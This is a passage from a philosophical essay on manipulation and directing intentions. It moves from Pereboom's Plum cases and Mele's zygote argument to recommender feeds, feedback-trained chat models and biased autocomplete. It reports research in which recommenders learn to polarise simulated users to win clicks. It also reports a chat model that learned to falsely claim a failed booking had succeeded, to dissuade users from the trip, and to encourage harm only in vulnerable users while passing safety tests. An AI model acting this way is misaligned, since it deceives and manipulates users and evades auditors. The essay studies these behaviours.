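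In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna (2014) gives two earlier examples. Richard Taylor imagined a physiologist who wires a man to an instrument and presses buttons to produce acts of will in him, including the will to pull a trigger. The man does what he wills, but Taylor calls him a puppet. Robert Kane used *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community whose members have learned from childhood to want only what they can have. Nobody punishes or coerces them, and they are thoroughly satisfied with what they want. Kane thinks their wills are still not their own, because their conditioners created their purposes.

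McKenna gives such arguments a common form:

1. If someone manipulates a person in a certain manner into an act, that person does not act freely and is not responsible, even though he meets the compatibilist's conditions.
2. In all relevant respects he is like a normal person who meets the same conditions and whose act follows from determinism.
3. So the normal person does not act freely and is not responsible either.

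Derk Pereboom supports the claim of likeness by small steps. His Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons, and in every version Plum meets four conditions that compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character and without an irresistible desire, he identifies with the desire he acts on, he responds to reasons in a stable and sane way, and he can regulate his conduct by moral reasons. The versions differ in how he came to reason as he does:

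- Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill.
- Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they cannot control him directly.
- Plum is an ordinary human being whose family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to prevent it.
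- Plum is an ordinary human being with a normal upbringing in a deterministic world.

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out Pereboom's reasoning. Plum is not responsible when the scientists press the button. No difference between neighbouring versions could explain why he would be responsible in one and not in the next. So he is not responsible in the deterministic world either. Pereboom explains all four verdicts by the fact that factors beyond Plum's control caused his decision. He adds that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that had come together by chance did the scientists' work.

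In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses the laws of nature and the state of the universe to work out which zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She then assembles that zygote atom by atom. The man, Ernie, grows up with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he deliberates rationally, judges that the act that will bring about the event is best, and performs it. The argument's premises are that Ernie is not responsible, because of the way his zygote came about, and that he doesn't differ in any relevant way from someone who grew from a natural zygote in the same universe. McKenna doubts that designing a person differs much from manipulating him, since the designer just starts before he exists.

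Diana is a hard case for the working definition. She selected Ernie's intention thirty years ahead, but she never adjusted her influence afterwards, because she had no need to. It would be strange to say that she directed him less than a persistent friend could. The definition should therefore allow the adjustment to come in advance. Diana would have built a different zygote if she had calculated that this one would grow into a man who refused. The pension company also chose its default ahead of time for its effect, but did not fit it to any particular worker.

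Pereboom's versions differ in this respect, even if he is right that Plum deserves no blame in any of them. The scientists with the button selected the murder. The family that raised Plum to be selfish probably wanted him to do well for himself and never thought of Ms White, so the murder was a by-product of his training. In the version with a normal upbringing, nobody selected the murder. So Plum could be blameless even if nobody directed him.

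### Whether the designed person lacks something

In what McKenna calls a soft-line reply, compatibilists agree that a manipulated Plum is not responsible but deny that he is like a normal person. They then have to say what he lacks. Buckareff thinks it is intentional agency, which is more basic than free will. He compares the button version to Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intention from his brain and chooses to produce exactly the nerve impulses that carry it out. The man's arm moves as he intended, but whether it moves is up to the scientist, so many philosophers deny that the man is acting. According to Buckareff, an agent must both start a process and guide it to its outcome. Plum starts the process when he sets out to decide what to do about Ms White, but the scientists guide it.

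Buckareff uses an implant to show that another mechanism in the causal chain is not always a problem. Suppose brain damage has left Plum unable to make decisions, and a device takes over the function of the missing tissue. The device enables him to decide but does not favor any particular result, whereas the scientists want a murder and make sure it happens. If they had instead pledged to help Plum achieve whatever goals he had, Buckareff would treat them like the implant, and they would share responsibility for his decision.

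Buckareff's argument is persuasive about an earlier version of the button story, in which the scientists produced each of Plum's mental states moment by moment. It is less persuasive about a single push. A rival's insult at breakfast could make a man more selfish all morning, and he would still deliberate and decide for himself. Buckareff can answer that the scientists, unlike the rival, guarantee a result they intend. But determinism also guarantees results, so the intention has to make the difference, and Pereboom's accidental machine has no intentions. Several philosophers whom Buckareff cites also rely on intention against the zygote argument, because Ernie, unlike people with natural origins, carries out someone else's plan, in his case Diana's.

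McKenna thinks soft-line replies only postpone the problem, because an opponent can revise the story to give Plum whatever the compatibilist says he lacks. To stop this, the compatibilist would have to show that nobody could, even in principle, artificially reproduce the causes of a free act, and McKenna sees no convincing way to do that. He recommends the hard-line reply, which denies that this kind of manipulation clearly removes responsibility.

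McKenna takes Pereboom's steps in reverse. He starts with the Plum who had a normal upbringing and describes him more fully. This man can feel remorse for the murder or take pride in it, he resents injuries and is grateful for kindness, and he grew up morally as other people do. Whether he is responsible must be left open at this stage, because that is the question in dispute. If neighbouring versions of the case don't differ in any relevant way, as Pereboom insists, it must also be left open whether Plum is responsible when the scientists press the button. McKenna doesn't claim to have shown that he is, and he grants that Pereboom gains some support from drawing attention to the hidden causes of Plum's actions.

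Most readers are more confident that Plum is innocent when scientists manipulate him than they are of any judgement about his ordinary counterpart. A firm conviction should settle an open question, so this favours Pereboom, unless readers' confidence comes from something other than determinism. It may well do so. The scientists wanted a murder and used Plum to commit it, and readers may excuse him because they blame the scientists more.

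If the hard-line reply is right, someone can be fully responsible for a decision that another person selected for him. Blaming Diana need not make Ernie less blameworthy. A person's good judgement and careful deliberation are then no evidence against someone else having directed him, because Diana chose Ernie for exactly those qualities.

Nobody can do to a real person what Diana did to Ernie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "global manipulation" for reprogramming all or most of someone's mental states, usually by supernatural or neurological means, and contrasts it with ordinary manipulation, such as Irving's attempt to make Tonya feel guilty. Few philosophers have examined how the two are related. One important difference is that Tonya had values and plans before Irving tried to manipulate her, and she can use them to notice that something is wrong and later to judge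 what he did. Ernie has no earlier values to judge by. His endorsement of his intention tells us nothing, since he would approve of whatever Diana had built him to approve of, and the same is true of the contented citizens of Walden Two. Endorsement is better evidence when the influence has left most of a person's mental states unchanged. Ordinary manipulation also often fails to change what the person thinks or feels.

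### The man on the water tower

Joel Rudinow gave an example in 1978 that involves no goddess or brain implant, and Noggle (2021) quotes it at length in *Manipulation in Politics*. Smith asks the admitting officer of a psychiatric clinic to take him in, saying that he has had another terrible fight with his wife and will otherwise end the night drunk and brawling. She refuses because the clinic is already overburdened. Smith tells her that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that she will have to admit him. Half an hour later he returns with policemen, who believe they have talked him down from suicide and suggest keeping him overnight. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's retelling, the officer is a psychiatrist, and the hospital's rules require her to admit him at the request of the police. She admits him even though he never fools her.

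Smith deceived the policemen, which Noggle calls psychological manipulation because it worked by changing their beliefs. The psychiatrist had no false belief. Smith got her to do what he wanted by changing her circumstances, which Noggle calls situational manipulation. The policemen were part of those circumstances, since their request made the rule apply.

The psychiatrist's intention to admit Smith meets the working definition. Smith selected that intention, and when a plain request failed to produce it, he tried something else. She formed it by reasoning correctly from true premises, with full knowledge of what he was doing. An influence can therefore direct someone without deceiving her or impairing her judgement. She could easily notice the influence, but it was hard to resist because she could not refuse without breaking a rule. In this respect Smith's method resembles coercion, since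 it made sending him home a much worse option, whereas manipulation as Raz describes it leaves the options unchanged.

Philosophers disagree about whether to call this manipulation. Claudia Mills, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, applies the word only to some of the influences that alter a person's inner state, while Anne Barnhill also applies it to changes in someone's situation that change her attitudes as a result. The line between changing a person's inner state and changing her situation is itself unclear. When Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya if she does Y, he changes her situation, since she can no longer do Y and keep her friend. Yet he seems to interfere with her mind at least as directly as Iago does in *Othello* when he merely moves a handkerchief to where it will arouse Othello's suspicion.

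Choice architecture is similar to the handkerchief case. When Carolyn moves the fruit to eye level, she changes the pupils' surroundings, but the change works by attracting their attention and leaves every dish as easy to buy as before. Noggle compares psychological manipulation to a trick, which gets someone to choose one option while the others stay open, and situational manipulation to a trap, which closes options. If that comparison is right, a cafeteria layout that steers people is more like a trick, even though the architect only moves the food.

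### Structuring the world so you can win

The political scientist William Riker made a study of situational tactics in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986). He called them "heresthetic" and described them as "structuring the world so you can win". One of his examples is the chairman of an aviation club who arranges a series of votes about which planes to lease so that the club ends up with his favourite. The trick is possible when a group has no stable collective preference. Suppose, with invented names, that Ann ranks three planes A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cora ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If everyone votes for the plane they like better in each pair, the order of the votes settles the result:

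| First vote | Second vote | Plane the club leases |
|---|---|---|
| A against B: A wins | A against C | C |
| B against C: B wins | B against A | A |
| A against C: C wins | C against B | B |

The chairman can get any of the three planes chosen without lying or changing anyone's ranking. He controls the outcome in Dennett's sense, though he does not control what the members want. Noggle separates such tactics from Smith's for a similar reason. Smith changed the psychiatrist's decision, whereas redrawing electoral districts to benefit a party can change who wins without changing anyone's vote. Like the pension default, these arrangements can direct an outcome without directing anyone's intentions.

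The members can resist if they see what is going on. If the club votes on B against C first, it ends up with A, which Ben likes least. But if Ben votes for C in that round, C wins and then beats A, so he gets his second choice. Voting this way takes some skill, and Andrew Sabl, whom Noggle also discusses, argues that learning to recognise such manoeuvres is often not worth an outsider's time. Politicians can make it harder by overwhelming people with procedural detail. An arrangement may be public and still work because few people understand it.

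Riker saw nothing wrong with the chairman's conduct, since no order of votes would have been neutral and the chairman could hardly be expected to pick one against his own interest. This is the argument from inevitability again, and Noggle objects to it using the example of electoral maps. There may be no single correct way to draw districts, but that does not make a map that deprives a group of voters of representation as legitimate as any other.

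Michel Foucault applies the idea of arrangement much more widely. In *The Subject and Power* (1982), he revives an old sense of "government" that covered guiding children, souls, families and the sick as well as running states. To govern in this sense is "to structure the possible field of action of others". Foucault thinks power acts on people's actions, so it requires people who could act in more than one way. A slave in chains is under physical constraint, and Foucault speaks of power over him only when he has some room to move or escape. On this account, Carolyn has power over the pupils even though her cafeteria leaves their options open, because she affects how they use those options.

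Foucault's account helps rebut the assumption that people who can choose freely among options must be governing themselves, but it is too broad to identify who directs whom. A school timetable or a street plan structures what people can do, often without anyone having chosen what a particular person will intend. The water tower case is better evidence of who directs whom, because it includes a person with a definite aim who changes his approach after a refusal.

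### Choosing for someone else's ends

In a 2005 paper examined in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sarah Buss denies that the wrong in manipulation has much to do with autonomy. A manipulator typically needs his victim to make a choice, and Buss argues that influence does not undermine a person's autonomy if she still makes the choice. She also rejects the idea that an autonomous person would refuse to let others manipulate her. She says that manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and often harmless, and that courtship might hardly be possible without them.

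Buss is right that the victim chooses. The psychiatrist decides to admit Smith, and even Ernie decides, on any ordinary description. Her conclusion about autonomy is more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that false beliefs can prevent someone from achieving the ends she has chosen, which is a loss of autonomy in one reasonable sense. The policemen chose to bring Smith to the clinic, but their aim was to save a suicidal man, and Smith was not suicidal. In courtship, a woman may welcome a suitor who hides his nerves and pretends to like her favourite films, yet be unwilling to accept one who hides his debts.

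Massimo Renzo agrees with Buss that manipulation leaves the victim able to choose, and he thinks this explains what is wrong with it. The manipulator leaves the victim's ability to respond to reasons intact and exploits it, so that her own deliberation serves his purposes and works against her. Renzo connects this with Kant's prohibition on using people merely as means, because the manipulator uses the capacity that, for Kant, makes a person worthy of respect. Renzo applies the same reasoning to well-meant manipulation. When Irving manipulates Tonya into staying away from her abusive partner, he serves one of her goals, but he still imposes on her his own end of seeing her reach it.

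Renzo's account explains better than Buss's how a person can make her own choice and still have a complaint about how someone obtained it. It fits the policemen very well. It fits the psychiatrist less clearly, because Renzo defines manipulation as getting people to fall short in responding to their reasons, and she doesn't fall short. Once the police have made their request, she has a good reason to admit Smith and acts on it. Only the other part of his account applies to her, that someone has used her agency for his own ends.

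Using someone's good sense for your own benefit doesn't by itself wrong them. A shopkeeper does this when he cuts the price of umbrellas on a wet day, and his customers have no complaint. The psychiatrist's grievance is that she had already considered Smith's request and refused it for a good reason, and he then used a rule meant for suicidal patients to get around her refusal.

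## A feed that learns what keeps its user watching

When the psychiatrist refused to admit him, Smith had to think up a new approach, and he had only one person to win over. A recommender system, the software that selects posts for a social media feed or videos for a "watch next" list, deals with millions of people and adjusts to each refusal automatically. It predicts how likely a user is to click each item, or how long she will watch it, and puts the items with the highest predictions at the top. Then it records what she does and updates its predictions. If she skips a cookery video, similar videos move down, and if she watches a football clip to the end, the next screen has more football.

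*‘Hypernudge’*, by the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), explains what is new about this by comparing a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything. But the hump slows ambulances as much as everyone else, and it stays the same whatever drivers do. If a driver ignores a suggested turn, Google Maps works out a new route from the car's new position and live traffic data. Yeung calls nudges like Google Maps hypernudges because they are personal and continuously correct themselves. The data flow in three directions: a user's behaviour changes what she sees next, the designer can store the data and reuse them elsewhere, and trends across the population change what each person sees.

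The working definition of directing an intention requires this kind of adjustment, but the purpose of the adjustment also matters. When a driver refuses a road, Google Maps drops it and finds another route to the destination she chose herself. A feed also drops any particular item easily, since its score doesn't depend on whether the user watches cookery or football. But the aim of keeping her watching stays fixed, and the company chose that aim. So if a feed directs an intention, it is probably the intention to watch one more item, which the user forms again every few minutes.

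Yeung considers hypernudges extremely powerful, partly because Facebook can reach millions of people with a single one, and partly because few people look beyond what the software ranks highly. Someone searching the web is free to read hundreds of thousands of results but will probably look at only a page or two. Ranking therefore affects what people see, but experiments are needed to find out how much it changes what they think or decide.

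Yeung distinguishes two complaints about such techniques. The first concerns motives, as when Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions in them affected what they posted. The second is that many nudges exploit flaws in people's reasoning, which Yeung thinks is disrespectful even when the purpose is good. Levy replies that a prominent position is an implicit recommendation, but this argument is weaker for a feed than for the cafeteria. An item's position at the top of a feed shows that the user is likely to click on it, which is a poor reason to think it worth her time.

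Isabel Richards (2025) also asks whether hypernudging threatens moral autonomy, a person's capacity to judge for herself what she ought to do. A navigation app seems fairly harmless here, but a feed could do more damage because it helps determine which appeals for help and accusations a person hears about. She still judges the cases she sees, but she can't weigh the ones that never appear, and she gets little practice in deciding what deserves her attention.

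### How changing the user can pay

A recommender can come to change its user's preferences without anyone having asked for this. Suppose that a system can show a user either varied items or items on a single theme. She clicks a varied item with probability 0.5 every time. She clicks a single-theme item with probability 0.3 for the first three showings and 0.9 afterwards, because by then she has got into the subject. The expected number of clicks adds up as follows:

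| Showings so far | Varied items | Single theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

A system that maximises only the next click will always pick the varied items, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. One that maximises total clicks over ten showings will pick the single theme, which is ahead from the fifth showing on. It can do this without a concept of taste, as long as it has records, from this user or others, in which people who saw three such items went on to click a lot.

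Systems that plan ahead usually discount later rewards, multiplying the value of a click by some factor for each step before it occurs. If the showings continue indefinitely, the single theme is better whenever that factor is above about 0.69 (the cube root of one third). By setting the factor, an engineer could determine whether the system changes users' tastes, even without considering those tastes.

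The system that maximises only the next click can also do harm. It won't show the user three items she is unlikely to click in order to create a taste for the theme. But if a friend sends her three items on it, her click probability rises to 0.9, and the system will then fill her feed with the theme.

The click records also don't show what kind of change took place. Many people need a few episodes to get into a good drama series and are glad they kept going. Others might be just as likely to click after seeing three alarming posts about crime, but wish they had never started. The numbers in the table would be the same in both cases.

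### Incentives to change what people want

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study this problem in recommenders that use reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked the same three articles about university politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click an article about federal politics next. The rewards therefore depend on interests that the system never observes. What a user reads may also change those interests, which gives the system a way to raise its later rewards by changing the user.

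*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a general method for finding such opportunities. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it affects. A system can have an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the system's decision through that variable to its reward. Posts affect a user's opinions and her opinions affect her clicks, so a system rewarded for clicks can have an incentive to control her opinions. The diagram shows only that the incentive is possible, not how strong it is or whether a particular system has learned to act on it.

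Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore distinguish between systems that could learn user tampering and systems that exploit it. A system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. In the click example, the single theme would stay at 0.3 in that other world, and the system would choose varied items throughout. In the actual world it chooses the theme, so it exploits the change in her taste. This comparison is a useful way to settle the question of aim because it doesn't require any view about what goes on in the system's mind, if it has one.

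Their simulation shows a system learning to do this. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began by clicking 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, drawing on some research about social media, that seeing the other side's content makes partisans prefer their own side's more strongly. With left-wing users, the trained system first showed centrist and left-wing items to identify their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing items, which they seldom clicked but which made them more left-wing. For the second half, it showed them left-wing items. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Its choices could not change centrists' preferences, and it gave them centrist items.

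A cruder strategy, which recommended at random for the first third of the time and then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as many clicks. The tampering gained little, yet the system learned to do it each time the researchers retrained it. Since they had built the polarising effect into their simulated users, the result shows that ordinary training can find and use such an effect, but not how often one exists in real feeds.

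*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured the harm to users, again in simulation. It scored the items users chose by three standards: the preferences they had at that moment, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. The long-term recommender maximised engagement over the whole interaction, and the penalised version was also rewarded for scoring well by the second and third standards.

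| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best by the standard companies normally use and worst by the others. Carroll and colleagues had set up the experiment to reward manipulation, since certain preferences made their users more predictable and so easier to satisfy. Real users may differ. But the table shows a general problem with asking whether users endorse a recommender. Judging by their current preferences, the users would rate the one that had changed them most as the best of the three. Ernie would approve of Diana's design for the same reason, though unlike these users he had no earlier preferences to compare with.

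A random feed is also an imperfect baseline, because it influences people even though Carroll and colleagues call the resulting changes "natural". Like randomly arranging Carolyn's dishes, randomizing the feed only ensures that nobody selected the influence for its effect.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions would come from a separate model of what the user liked before the feed influenced her. In the click example, the theme would then earn 3.0 over ten showings and the varied items would earn 5.0, so the system would have no reason to cultivate the taste. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend this to things they call "delicate", which are easy to harm by influencing them deliberately and whose ideal state is hard to specify.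 Political beliefs may be an example. The system learns only from the effects of its actions that don't come about by changing the delicate thing.

A system trained this way can still change people's beliefs as a side effect. In the favourable case, Farquhar and colleagues say, beliefs are like a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it. If so, removing the incentive to change them makes the system reasonably safe, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how to prove it. Kasirzadeh and Evans see another drawback. If a user takes up politics on her own, a system that relies on an old model of her will keep withholding political articles. The mathematics doesn't determine which changes in a person's interests are her own, so the designer has to decide.

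### Chat models that learn from a thumbs-up

The same incentive arises when a company trains a chat model on its users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, to get more approval from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted it to.

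A booking test bears most directly on intentions. A user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and she couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned either to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip, by asking questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Unlike the assistant in the weekend example, which left the user's distal intention alone and filled in the details, this model learned to undermine the distal intention, because a user who no longer wants to travel won't mind having no ticket.

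Williams and colleagues also tried making only 2% of the users vulnerable in therapy-like conversations. The background text described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users while giving the rest proper advice. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. These models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

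Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could give false reassurance. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes left subtler manipulation in place.

The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The descriptions also made vulnerable people easier to spot than they may be in real life. Still, the result requires only that a few users reward harmful answers and that something in their messages distinguishes them from other users. Neither condition seems far-fetched.

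### What experiments on real feeds have found

For some years, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms have little effect on people's politics. In studies published in 2023, researchers worked with Meta to change what some users saw around the 2020 American election. According to Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right*, turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that these experiments could not show whether the algorithm had already influenced people before the researchers switched it off.

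Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, addressed this with an experiment run without the platform's cooperation. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Some participants had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the study could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

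Switching on X's algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved users' opinions to the right. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and their views on the war in Ukraine shifted somewhat towards the Kremlin's. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost, in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, that the effects ranged from about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. These are small effects, since one of 0.1 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Widmer added that they took only seven weeks to appear, whereas people have used such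 feeds for years, but the effect might level off after a month or two.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which agrees with the Facebook finding, and switching it on did not detectably change which party people identified with. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, from the University of St.Gallen, suggests that party identity may take much longer to change than opinions about current issues.

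The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off seems to result partly from users' own decisions. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media, and that users who saw its selection began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after it was switched off. This is the stability that Bratman describes, since following an account settles what a person will see from then on, and few people go back to reconsider. The algorithm's influence can therefore continue after it is switched off. This makes a feed harder to resist than it looks, because being able to switch the algorithm off protects a user less once she has followed its suggestions.

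The experiment is good evidence of dependence, at least for one platform in one summer, but it is not evidence of aim. The results would look the same whether the algorithm promoted activists because their posts got more clicks, with the political shift as a by-product, or because someone wanted the shift.

In another experiment, the researchers chose the effect themselves. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day study of 1,256 X users during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved them up or down in each participant's feed. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that hostility to the opposing party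 rose among participants who saw more of these posts and fell among those who saw fewer. The researchers compared the size of the change to the change that normally occurs in the United States over about three years. According to the University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026), the effect appeared across political affiliations.

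This is compatible with the Facebook result. Replacing an algorithm with a chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects may partly cancel out, while Piccardi and colleagues changed one thing that they expected to matter. But both experiments on X mainly measured opinions and feelings, and someone who dislikes Republicans a little less doesn't necessarily intend to do anything. Users' decisions to follow new accounts are the clearest evidence that a feed changed what people set out to do.

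### Directing without meaning to

If nobody at X wanted to change its users' opinions, it is unclear whether anyone, or anything, directed them. Joris Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation require a manipulative intention or attitude, and that in many cases of algorithmic ranking one can't identify any. On those accounts, a feed that changes people by accident doesn't manipulate them.

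Graff concludes that the complaint about feeds should be about autonomy, not that feeds are harmless. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* gives two conditions for autonomy. People must be able to act on considerations that really count in favour of what they do, and their reasons must fit with their wider commitments and plans. Graff thinks that feeds often undermine both. The second condition seems to fit the case of someone who opens an app to check when a concert starts and looks up forty minutes later. She had some reason to watch each video, but none of them had anything to do with her plans for the evening. A gripping novel can have the same effect, so the condition probably needs to take account of how often this happens or whether she minds.

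The opposite answer is that directing someone doesn't require intent. The definitions of user tampering don't mention intent, and a user whose tastes have changed may not care whether anybody meant to change them. This answer doesn't have to count the weather as directing people, because the weather doesn't adjust when someone goes out anyway. A recommender's training keeps what worked and discards what didn't, as the working definition requires. A feed also differs in this way from the natural forces that Frankfurt imagined in Black's place.

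*The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, a collection of essays, covers people's interactions with autonomous systems as well as with one another. Jessica Pepp and colleagues and Sven Nyholm have explored a middle position, on which machines manipulate only in a looser sense than people do. Similarly, saying that a virus exploits a cell is informative, but nobody blames the virus. The position seems right about blame, but it leaves open what a machine must have in common with a human manipulator for the word to apply even loosely.

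*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, offers a possible answer. It defines intention in AI systems mathematically, using the same causal diagrams as control incentives. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it acts as it does to bring that outcome about, and so would have no reason to act that way if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

In the click example, suppose the user's taste would have developed exactly as it did whatever the system showed her. The system could then have shown varied items in the first three places and the theme after that, for 1.5 + 6.3 = 7.8 clicks instead of 7.2. Showing the theme in the first three places was worthwhile only because it changed her taste, so on this definition the system intended the change. Now suppose she had clicked the theme with probability 0.6 from the start, rising to 0.9 as before. Even if her taste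 were guaranteed to develop, replacing the first three showings with varied items would lose clicks. Those clicks were a sufficient reason to show the theme, so the change in her taste was a side effect.

This notion is thinner than Bratman's because it doesn't require the system to stay committed to the change or plan around it. But it distinguishes aims from by-products, and researchers can test it by changing the circumstances and observing what the system does. The system's behavior is better evidence than its own account. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models write out their reasoning, some of it looked strategic, but most of it served to justify whatever the training had rewarded.

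Klenk's theory requires only carelessness about the person's reasons, so it applies to the people who build the system more than to the ranking rule, which can't take care and so can hardly be careless. A company can be careless, and one that trains a feed on clicks alone lets the user's reasons affect the feed only when they produce clicks. The theory may be too broad, since someone who writes a catchy jingle also ignores the listener's reasons. It fits best when the company has been told what its system does. An engineer who chose clicks as the target might not have foreseen that the feed would change anyone's opinions, but a company can't use that excuse if it has read an experiment showing this effect in its own feed and kept the same target.

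## A writing assistant that suggests the next words

A feed chooses among posts that other people have written, while a writing assistant supplies words that its user may publish as her own. Suppose a woman is writing a post about whether social media is good for society. She types "In my experience" and pauses, and grey text appears after the cursor, completing her sentence. She can press Tab to accept it or keep typing to dismiss it. Many email programs and word processors offer suggestions like these. Researchers have tested what happens when the language model that generates them favours one side.

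This case is more closely connected to intentions than most of the feed experiments, which measured opinions and feelings. The writer's distal intention is to say what she thinks about social media. It is a partial plan, because she hasn't worked out which points to make, and she fills it in by deciding what to write, sentence by sentence. She sees the suggestions while she is making those decisions.

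### What biased suggestions do to a text and its writer

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment of this kind. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences for an online discussion about social media. About a third wrote unaided, a third had an assistant that favoured social media, and a third had one that criticised it. Both assistants ran on GPT-3, an early large language model, and showed a suggestion about a second and a half after the writer stopped typing.

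The researchers needed two hidden instructions to keep GPT-3 arguing for one side. The first, placed before the participant's text, told the model to explain why social media was good (or bad). But when a participant argued firmly for the opposite view, the suggestions began to follow her, much as Google Maps adapts after a missed turn. The researchers then added a second instruction just before her latest sentence. The assistant still continued from that sentence, but now headed for the conclusion they had picked.

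A separate group of 500 people judged the finished posts sentence by sentence. Unaided writers argued that social media was good for society in 28% of their sentences and that it was bad in 38%. Each assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would support its side, which is enough to raise 28% to about 44%.

The writers' own answers changed too. In a survey after the task, 35% of the unaided writers said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. So the assistant probably changed the answers of at least ten people in a hundred, though nobody can identify them, as with the pension default. The effect in each direction was about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly twice that of X's feed algorithm. But Jakesch and colleagues measured the effects minutes after the writing, not over several weeks, and thought they would probably fade.

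Some of the change in the posts came from paid participants accepting suggestions to finish sooner, since those who wrote fastest moved furthest towards the assistant's side. But those who took four to six minutes still moved about half as far as the fastest group, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the suggestions called them unbalanced, and only 30% of those who disagreed did.

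The team got a similar result with a second topic, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). In 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers published two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in all. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, some had a GPT-3.5 assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests, and others read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than those who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect.

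The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. This group was self-selected, so it may differ from the other participants. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, which should make this group look less influenced than it was.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with an assistant that ran on GPT-4. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views shifted. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.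 Those who used the assistant again moved towards its side, while those who wrote unaided did not. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

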